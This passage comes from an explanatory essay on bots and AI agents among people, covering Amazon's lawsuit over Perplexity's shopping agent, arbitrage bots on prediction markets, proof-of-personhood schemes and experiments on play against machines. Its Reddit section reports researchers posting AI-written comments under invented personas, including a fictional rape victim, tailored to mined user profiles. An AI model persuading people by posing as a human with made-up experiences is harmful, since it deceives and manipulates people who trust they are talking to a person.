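Organisers can also print the buyer's name on the ticket and check identity documents at the door. This makes the ticket nearly worthless to a broker, however many accounts the broker has. It also slows entry and creates trouble for fans who fall ill or bought the ticket as a present. Organisers can let fans return tickets or resell them at the original price, which keeps most of the protection against brokers.

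### Amazon's fight with shopping agents

A shopping agent finds products, compares prices and can complete a purchase for its user. According to *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* (Stenlund, 2026), OpenAI, Meta, Google and Instinct have all launched one in the past year. These agents usually take nothing from other shoppers, so the main conflict is with the stores.

In 2025 the AI company Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. The agent takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. As the blog Educated Guesswork points out, such an agent can use an ordinary website whether or not the site's owner wants it to.

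Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it would not allow Perplexity's agents in its store. Browsers identify themselves with a line of text called a *user-agent string*, but Comet's did not reveal when an agent was active, which made the agent hard to block. In its complaint, which PPC Land summarises, Amazon says it found a way to block the agent on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got past the block. The companies dispute whether Perplexity changed Comet's identification on purpose.

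Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It argued that Perplexity was trespassing even though the trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick" (Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025)). In March 2026 a district judge who considered the case a close call ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's store. An appeals court soon suspended the order.

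In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), three Ninth Circuit judges cancelled the lower court's order on 4 August. The hacking law punishes a person who "accesses" a computer without authorisation, and the judges held that the customer was the one accessing Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's, but received screenshots from the customer's computer and sent instructions back. The judges also worried that if this counted as hacking, customers could face criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

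Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the judges either. It argued that the agent might not choose the best price or delivery method, but the judges considered this too abstract. Amazon's evidence of security risks was limited.

Amazon lost its injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent, but the judges limited their ruling to the facts before them and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, went further than the ruling by describing retailers as facing agents that no statute lets them keep out.

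The appeals court rejected another request from Amazon to block Perplexity on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals judges (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*).

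The day before, Amazon had started blocking Muse, a new agent from Meta, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Muse could test the limits of the August ruling. It runs on Meta's cloud computers, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), whereas Comet runs on the customer's own machine. A court might therefore decide that Meta does access Amazon's computers.

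### Whose permission does an agent need?

Amazon compares shopping agents with food delivery apps, which it says operate openly and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. In a warning letter to Perplexity, Amazon (2025) argued that agents must identify themselves so that a store can monitor them and restrict those that harm its customers. Agents may also pose a security risk, because an agent inside a customer's account may be able to see private information and spend money. Amazon says Muse appears to capture and store login details, but Meta says the agent can use them without seeing them.

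Amazon may also be protecting its advertising revenue, which was $68 billion last year, about 10% of its total revenue, according to TechSpot. Advertisements have little influence on an agent that goes straight to the cheapest suitable product.

Perplexity argues that an agent is like an employee or assistant the customer has hired, and that Amazon has no right to forbid one (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*). The EFF, a digital rights group, and the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University filed briefs opposing Amazon's reading of the hacking laws.

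The comparison with a human assistant is of limited help to Perplexity, because a shopkeeper can ask a customer's assistant to leave. But if a store can refuse every outside agent, its customers may be left with the store's own, and a store has little reason to have its agent mention lower prices elsewhere. Amazon launched agent products in 2025.

Requiring agents to identify themselves would mostly favour the stores, because they could then easily block them. Customers would have a real choice of agents only if stores also had to accept some of them, perhaps those that met a security standard.

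eBay decides which agents to accept. Its new user agreement took effect for existing users on 20 February 2026, according to Morton (2026), in *eBay Explicitly Bans AI “Buy For Me” Agents*. Without eBay's permission, nobody may use buy-for-me agents, bots driven by language models or "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review" (PYMNTS's *eBay Blocks Use of AI ‘Buy-For-Me’ Agents*). eBay had already added a similar prohibition in December 2025 to its instructions for automated visitors, as CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* reports, but such instructions stop only software that obeys them.

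In *Ebay joins Amazon in tightening control over AI shopping agents*, EMARKETER expects the rule to cover Amazon's shopping agent but not OpenAI's, which eBay has helped to test. Amazon, which excludes other companies' agents from its store, would then face the same treatment at eBay.

In November 2026 some online stores accepted shopping agents and others, including Amazon, still blocked them, according to Marketplace's *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026). If enough shoppers move to stores that accept agents, the others will have a commercial reason to reconsider, whatever the courts decide.

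### Bots on prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 48 cents implies a chance of about 48%. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that people on Polymarket trade with each other rather than against the company. Before fees, one trader's gain is another's loss, as in poker.

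A trader can sometimes profit through *arbitrage*, which requires no opinion about the event. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the event happens costs 48 cents, and one that pays $1 if it does not costs 49 cents. Someone who buys both spends 97 cents and is certain to receive $1. Similar opportunities arise when the prices of several possible election winners do not add up to $1, or when prices in two related markets are inconsistent. Arbitrage suits bots because they can check thousands of prices continuously.

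*Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) identified about $39.6 million in arbitrage profits on Polymarket. The most successful account made about $2 million, or 5% of the total. Other traders paid for these profits by buying or selling at slightly worse prices than they could have got, though few would notice a difference of a cent or two. The study added up profits by account without establishing which accounts were bots, so the bots' share is unknown. Bots may also make money in other ways, such as reacting to news before people update their prices.

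A small share of Polymarket accounts, called *wallets*, does most of the trading. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) analysed more than 3.1 million wallets and found that the top 1% accounted for 79.2% of financial participation. Among traders who post prices for others to accept, the top 1% accounted for 84.1% of volume, according to *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026). Much of this trading is probably automated, because updating so many prices by hand would be very hard. But 1% of 3.1 million is 31,000 wallets, which must include many enthusiastic individuals, and large traders can lose money too.

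Ordinary users also lose money for reasons unrelated to bots. *Polymarket-v1 Database* found that contracts on unlikely events tend to be overpriced, as bets on outsiders are in horse racing. If a contract costs 5 cents and has a 4% chance of paying $1, its buyers lose a fifth of their money on average, whether the seller is a bot or a person. The total losses of small traders would therefore greatly overstate the losses that bots cause.

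AI models do not automatically win on prediction markets. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), AI models traded real money on Kalshi and Polymarket in February and March 2026. They lost money on Kalshi but lost much less on Polymarket, where they could choose from all the available markets. Luck alone could produce differences of about 5% over such a short period, and models have improved considerably since then. Still, the result suggests that a simple program that spots mismatched prices could do better than a general-purpose model that tries to forecast events.

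A trading fee can make arbitrage less profitable. In the example above, a fee of 2 cents per contract would turn the bot's 3-cent profit into a 1-cent loss. Ordinary traders would pay the fee too, and mismatched prices would last longer because nobody would have a reason to correct them. Polymarket has collected fees, but these also bring in revenue, so they do not show that the company wants fewer bots. A speed bump would target fast reactions to news more precisely than a fee.

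### Secret AI debaters on Reddit

People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's view, the poster gives its writer a symbol called a *delta*. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments there from dozens of accounts. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the researchers read each comment before posting it to check that it was not harmful or unethical.

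The comments came from invented people, including a male rape victim, a domestic violence counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Live Science reports that another program searched users' profiles to help tailor replies to them.

According to The Decoder, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13. PC Gamer reported the researchers' claim that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than people's.

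That comparison is hard to interpret. The AI comments often cited invented personal experiences, so the experiment measured the effect of convincing lies as well as good arguments. Many people write quick comments, whereas the program tried to persuade every time and had read about the person it was addressing. A delta can also mean that a comment seriously challenged a view without reversing it, and it is weak evidence of what the poster believed a month later. The figures come from a draft that the researchers decided not to publish and that was never peer reviewed.

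The results show that AI comments could persuade people who believed they were talking to another person. They are much weaker evidence that AI argues several times better than a person who is trying equally hard.

The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers and told users about it on 26 April 2025. "People do not come here to discuss their views with AI", they wrote, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Will Bralick had made a similar point about chess in 1990. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using data from the forum without experimenting on its users.

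The university initially stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025)). It then promised to investigate and review how it assesses such research. Reddit's chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and said the company was considering legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias also judged it unethical in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*.

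The researchers considered it impractical to ask for consent beforehand, because people may respond differently if they know they are arguing with a machine. An opt-in like the one DeepMind used for its anonymous AlphaStar matches would have reached fewer people, and perhaps more trusting ones. But no participant would have learned months later that the rape victim they had confided in was fictional.

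### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Ticket limits and bans on duplicate accounts would be easier to enforce if a site could check that each account belonged to a different living person. *Proof of personhood* schemes try to establish this. Some rely on government identity documents, and some on existing members who vouch for people they know. Others use physical traits, such as World, a project co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which scans people's irises.

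A well-designed scheme does not have to reveal anyone's name to the site. It can work like this:

1. An issuer checks that someone is a real person who does not already have a credential, and registers a secret key stored on the person's phone.
2. When the person joins a site, the phone combines the key with the site's name to produce a code. It also proves mathematically that the key is registered, without disclosing it.
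3. The same person always gets the same code on that site, so the site can refuse a second account. Other sites receive different codes, so they cannot use them to compare records.

The issuer still has to keep some information to recognise people who come back for a second credential. If that information comes from irises and leaks, people cannot replace it as they would a password. Kenya suspended World's iris scanning in 2023 and Spain in 2024, both over concerns about personal data. A badly designed scheme could also let the issuer record every site a person joins. Even a well-designed one might deter someone who wants to discuss an abusive partner on a forum and does not trust the mathematics meant to keep them anonymous.

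Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document. Others lack a suitable phone, have an eye condition that prevents a scan, or have reason to fear the government that issues the documents. Vouching schemes avoid some of these problems but shut out people who know no members.

Proof of personhood would also make false positives more harmful. If a site wrongly bans a chess player today, the player can open another account, even if the rules forbid it. If each person had only one credential, the mistake could exclude that player permanently, and from several sites if those sites shared an issuer's list of banned users. A fair scheme would therefore need a much better appeals process than most sites have.

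These schemes suit ticket sales best because the main problem there is one buyer with many accounts. But a broker can still rent other people's identities, much as the Siberian poker bot operators borrowed them. If a broker expects to make $300 on each of four tickets, it can pay someone $200 to buy all four and still keep $1,000. Named tickets make renting less useful, since the person who bought the ticket also has to turn up.

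If r/changemyview had limited each person to one account, the Zurich researchers would have had a handful of accounts instead of dozens, but they could still have posted AI-written comments from each one. On a prediction market site, a verified trader with a single account can run a bot in every market. Proof of personhood would do even less to settle Amazon's dispute with Perplexity, because both companies already agree that the customer is a real person.

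## Experiments on how people behave against machine opponents

People may leave a poker site full of bots because they lost money, disliked losing to machines, or hated not knowing which opponents were machines. Records from real sites rarely show which reason mattered most, but an experimenter can change one factor and hold the others fixed. In experiments, people tend to enjoy a game less when they think the opponent is a computer, and a stronger opponent can discourage them slightly, whether it is a person or a machine. There is much less evidence about how people respond when they don't know which opponents are machines, and few experiments have let people leave.

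### Enjoyment against people and computers

Ito (2026), in *Game AI Not Fun?*, reviewed 20 studies of competitive games. Each compared playing against an opponent whom participants believed to be human with playing against a known computer. The games ranged from rock-paper-scissors to first-person shooters. Nine studies reported suitable figures, and Ito combined 25 comparisons from them using a measure called Hedges' g:

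g = (average score against a person − average score against a computer) / standard deviation

The measure also includes a small correction for sample size. The scores covered motivation, how pleasant people's emotions were, and signs of excitement such as heart rate.

The pooled value was 0.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.32 to 0.94. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person playing a human opponent scores higher than about 74% of people playing a computer.

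The results varied widely. Ito's estimates imply that the true effect has a standard deviation of about 0.52 across comparisons, so roughly one comparison in nine would favour the computer.

Some of the pooled effect may come from differences in how the opponents played. In six of the nine studies, the experimenters misled participants about whether they were playing a person or a computer, so participants faced the same kind of opponent whichever they were told. The ten comparisons from those studies have a simple average of 0.44. The other three studies used real people and real computer opponents, and their 15 comparisons average 1.12. But two of those three provided all the measurements of heart rate, sweating and facial muscles, which tended to show larger differences than questionnaires about motivation. The type of measurement could therefore explain much of the gap.

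Yokoi and Nakayachi tested in two papers whether people chose to play the same opponent again, which is the measure closest to exit. The result in one paper implies that the odds of choosing another game were about three times as high against a person as against an AI. If half the participants would play the AI again, three quarters would play the person again. The other paper, on people who had lost at a task requiring logical thinking, reported three experiments with almost no difference (g of −0.05, 0.05 and 0.19). A computer opponent can evidently be less enjoyable without making people less willing to try again.

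Ito's review suggests that people enjoy even an ordinary computer opponent less than a human one. It doesn't show how they feel about a computer that always wins, because Ito lists the opponent's strength among the influences that researchers still need to examine.

### The opponent's description and its play

Ferraz and Houf (2026), in *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, separated what people read about an opponent from how it played. Their 1,395 participants played an online auction in which two players bid for a prize of 100 points. Each click raised the bid by 5 points. Both players paid their final bids, but only the higher bidder won the prize, and only the player who was behind could stop.

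These rules tempt people to bid more than the prize is worth. Suppose the prize is worth 100 points, the leading bid is 100 and the other player has bid 95. That player loses 95 points by stopping, but only 5 by bidding 105 and winning. The player who has been outbid then faces the same choice.

Each pair played 30 rounds. Participants faced another person, an AI trained to imitate human bidders, or an AI trained to play optimally. Beforehand, they read that they would face one of these, that there was an even chance of either of two types, or just that they had "an opponent". Some read only that it was "an AI". Every description was true, so nobody who read that the opponent was human faced a machine. But each type of opponent appeared under several descriptions, which let the researchers estimate the two effects separately:

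median price = 56.2 + effects of the description + effect of the actual opponent

The price is the highest bid at the end of a round, averaged over the 30 rounds. The median price was 56.2 for pairs of people who had read only that they faced "an opponent".

| What changed | Effect on the median price, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Description mentioned a person | +6.7 | 1.0 to 12.3 |
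| Description mentioned an AI trained to play optimally | −8.8 | −15.8 to −1.8 |
| Description mentioned an AI trained to imitate people | +0.3 | No detectable effect |
| Description mentioned only "an AI" | −3.2 | No detectable effect |
| Opponent was the imitating AI | −9.3 | −17.0 to −1.7 |
| Opponent was the optimising AI | −9.3 | −15.6 to −3.0 |

For example, the model's predicted median is 54.1 points (56.2 + 6.7 − 8.8) for people who were told they had an even chance of facing a person or an optimising AI and who actually faced a person.

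People became more cautious when they read that the AI played optimally, but the plain label "an AI" had no clear effect. The two programs lowered prices by the same amount, although the optimising one earned an average of 171 points over the 30 rounds and the imitating one lost an average of 12. Further analysis suggests that the descriptions changed how often people raised their own bid when they were already ahead, but had little effect on how they responded when behind.

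Lower bids should not count as giving up here. Since both players pay, bidding less is often the sensible choice.

The actual opponent affected whether both players finished with a profit. Both did in 14.9% of pairs of people, some of whom settled into taking turns to win cheaply, but in only 5.1% of pairs with an AI. Ferraz and Houf attribute the difference to how they trained their programs. Both programs learned from 206 human pairs, only 28 of which had ended with both players in profit, so the training data contained few examples of successful cooperation. Other programs might cooperate much better.

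After the last round, participants earned a small bonus if they correctly guessed whether they had faced a person or an AI. They guessed "AI" 78% of the time, and 67% of those who had faced a person guessed it too. Even among those truthfully told that their opponent was definitely human, 61% thought it was an AI. Guesses of "AI" were right 55.5% of the time, when 48% of participants had faced one, so a guess was very weak evidence of what the opponent was. Online chess and poker players have more experience of their games, but this is another reason to be careful about accusing opponents because they seemed to play like machines.

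The experiment does not show whether people find it worse not to know if their opponent is a person, because its main model assumes that the descriptions "the opponent is a person" and "the opponent may be a person" have the same effect. The researchers also gave everyone in a session the same description, so other differences between sessions could explain some of the apparent effects.

### Working against a faster robot

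In 2019, Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues reported an experiment at Cornell University in *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*. Sixty people worked beside a robot arm. They counted the letter G in strings of 20 characters and put a block in the bin with the matching number, while the robot did the same task. Each person played ten two-minute rounds for prizes of up to $3.80, and the robot's speed changed at random between rounds. The person's chance of winning was

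p = (person's score − robot's score + 50) / 100

A person who scored 20 had a 65% chance of winning against a robot that scored 5, but a 25% chance against one that scored 45. One more correct answer always added one percentage point, so someone who cared only about average earnings had the same reason to work hard in both cases.

People nevertheless worked slightly less against a faster robot. When its score rose from 5 to 45, theirs fell by 1.7 points on average, or about 8%. They also liked the robot about 0.6 points less on a five-point scale, although they considered it more competent. Their confidence in their own ability fell by 0.9 points on a seven-point scale, though the task had not changed. This drop hardly shrank when the analysis accounted for their lower scores.

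The researchers had predicted the loss of effort from a theory of disappointment. Let v be the prize and λ the weight a person puts on a disappointment compared with an equally large pleasant surprise. Their model implies that the value of a small increase in the chance of winning is proportional to

v × [1 + (λ − 1)(2p − 1)]

If λ is 1.5, the part in brackets is 1.15 when the chance of winning is 65% and 0.75 when it is 25%. Someone who expects to lose will not be very disappointed by losing, but working harder would raise their hopes. The theory also predicts that larger prizes increase both effort and the discouraging effect of a fast robot. The experiment did not clearly show either, so it only partly supports the theory.

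Dreyfuss, Heffetz and colleagues (2023), in *Additive vs. Subtractive Earning in Shared Human-Robot Work Environments*, repeated the experiment with 60 other people and changed the sign in front of the robot's score:

p = (person's score + robot's score) / 100

Now a person who scored 20 had a 25% chance beside the slow robot and a 65% chance beside the fast one. The discouraging effect disappeared. People's scores rose slightly with the robot's, though this could easily be random variation. They liked the robot more when it worked faster. Their confidence in themselves still fell as the robot improved, but much less than before.

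How much people liked the robot therefore depended on whether its speed helped or hurt their chance of winning. This may help explain why people played alongside the program in most of OpenAI Five's public games.

Neither robot experiment included a human competitor for comparison. But in an earlier experiment by Gill and Prowse, people competed with each other under the same kind of prize rule, and each extra point for the rival lowered a person's score by about 0.045 points. The figure for the robot was 0.043. The tasks differed and the earlier estimate is imprecise, but the two figures don't suggest that people found a strong robot more discouraging than a strong person.

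### Superstars and the players they beat

Researchers can use sport to study how people respond to strong opponents they know are human. In *Quitters Never Win* (2011), Jennifer Brown compared golfers' scores in professional tournaments with and without Tiger Woods, then the dominant player. When Woods played, the others took about 0.2 more strokes in the first round and 0.8 more over the whole tournament. Brown told Kellogg Insight that the other golfers were "scaling back their effort" when they expected Woods to win.

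Connolly and Rendleman (2014) disputed this finding in *The (Adverse) Incentive Effects of Competing with Superstars*, arguing that Brown's design was flawed and that correcting it left no evidence of the effect. One problem is that golfers in the same tournament share conditions such as damp grass and awkward hole positions. If 100 of them play badly on a hard course, their scores are closer to one piece of evidence about Woods's effect than to 100.

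Babington, Goerg and Kitchens (2017), in *Do Tournaments with Superstars Encourage or Discourage Competition?*, found a similar first-round effect when they approximately reproduced Brown's sample. They then added more tournaments and allowed for shared conditions and each golfer's good and bad spells. Top-ranked golfers still scored 0.68 strokes worse in the first round when Woods played, but the 95% interval was about zero to 1.4. For the whole tournament, the interval was −0.9 to 3.1 strokes. These intervals are too wide to rule out the effect Brown reported.

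Babington and colleagues also found no robust evidence of discouragement among rivals of the golfer Annika Sörenstam or the skiers Hermann Maier and Lindsey Vonn. Lower-ranked men were more likely to complete downhill races when Maier took part. Downhill racers get practice runs, so these men might have learned from watching a better skier choose a route.

Prizes for lower places may also keep people trying. Babington and colleagues describe a model by Szymanski and Valletti in which three players compete for two prizes. As one player becomes unbeatable, the other two behave as if they were in a separate contest for second prize. In a tournament that pays $700 for first place and $300 for second, they would compete for the $300. By the same reasoning, people can still have a good reason to compete in an event that a machine always wins if the best human gets a worthwhile prize.

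Chess allows a more direct test because each game has only two players. *The Queen's Gambit* (Bilen and Matros, 2023) analysed more than two million moves from elite tournaments between 1962 and 2019, using an engine to measure mistakes and a neural network to estimate how difficult each position was. Players made more mistakes than expected against stars such as Bobby Fischer and Magnus Carlsen, even in games of similar difficulty. Nerves or intimidation could explain this, but a great player may also create problems that the difficulty measure misses.

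A star also affected games between other players. They played better than usual against each other when the star was only slightly stronger than them, and worse when the star was far ahead. An engine is much further ahead of the best people than Fischer ever was, so admitting one might harm play in the rest of the tournament. Players may have less reason to feel discouraged, though, if they see the engine as outside their own competition.

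There is also some evidence that people avoid contests they expect to lose. Bilen and Matros cite research by Archak in which contestants on Topcoder, a site for programming contests, tended to avoid human superstars. American chess players who opted out of games against strong programs could therefore have been avoiding a likely loss, even if some also objected to machines.

### Disclosure, cooperation and trading

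When a machine is a partner, people may treat it worse once they know it is a machine. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Human-Machine Interactions* summarises a 2019 experiment by Ishowo-Oloko and five colleagues. Participants repeatedly played the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Both do better if they cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain in any single round by not cooperating.

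Participants read true or false information about whether their partner was a person or a bot, then played a game with that partner. The false information made it possible to separate the effect of the bots' behaviour from the effect of believing a partner was a bot. Bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but lost this advantage when participants knew their partner was a bot. Participants stayed biased against bots even after playing with ones that cooperated.

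This gives operators a reason to hide bots even when the bots behave well. It also contrasts with the auction, where the plain label "an AI" had no detectable effect, perhaps because cooperation, unlike bidding, depends on trusting a partner or caring what happens to them.

Merely expecting machines in a market may also change how people trade. In *Bubbles in hybrid markets*, Farjam and Kirchkamp (2018) ran laboratory markets that differed only in whether people expected algorithms to take part. Bubbles, in which prices rise well above what an asset is worth, were clearly smaller when people expected algorithms. The traders might have thought a program would be less likely than a person to buy an overpriced asset from them later.

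Leal and Hanaki in 2018, and Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat in 2023, did not find this effect. In their experiments, announcing that robots might be present did not change how closely prices matched the asset's value. The markets differed in design, so the effect may depend on what people think the algorithms will do. The auction experiment fits that explanation, because bidders reacted to a description of optimal play but not to the word "AI" alone.

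### Few experiments let people leave

Most of these experiments were too short to show whether people would eventually give up an activity. A poker player who loses every week for six months has much more reason to consider quitting than the participants did. The typical participant in the online auction study spent 17 minutes on it, and the 100-point prize was worth 20 pence. The robot study took about 45 minutes and paid an average of $18.89, including $10 for taking part.

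People in the robot study had a limited way to exit, since they could stop a round early and wait for the next. One participant reported skipping rounds that paid too little or looked too hard. But nobody had to give up a hobby, a rating or an income to do so. Students in the speed-bump experiment could choose to spend nothing on speed, but they still had to take part in the market.

Two studies in Ito's review recorded how long and how often people played over several sessions. Both involved exercise, one through a game for arm rehabilitation and the other through an online cycling game for children. People have different reasons for continuing with physical therapy than for playing ranked matches, so these studies are a poor guide to whether players would leave a game because of bots.

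A better experiment would let people stop playing at any time and earn a fixed amount per minute doing something else. It would divide them into six groups by combining two chances of winning, such as 50% and 10%, with three descriptions of the opponent: a person, a machine, or an even chance of either. If people left sooner when they usually lost, regardless of the description, losing would be the main reason they left. If they left soonest when they didn't know whether the opponent was a person or a machine, uncertainty would be a separate reason. The experiment would have to run for several weeks, because people may tolerate a run of losses one evening but not every evening.
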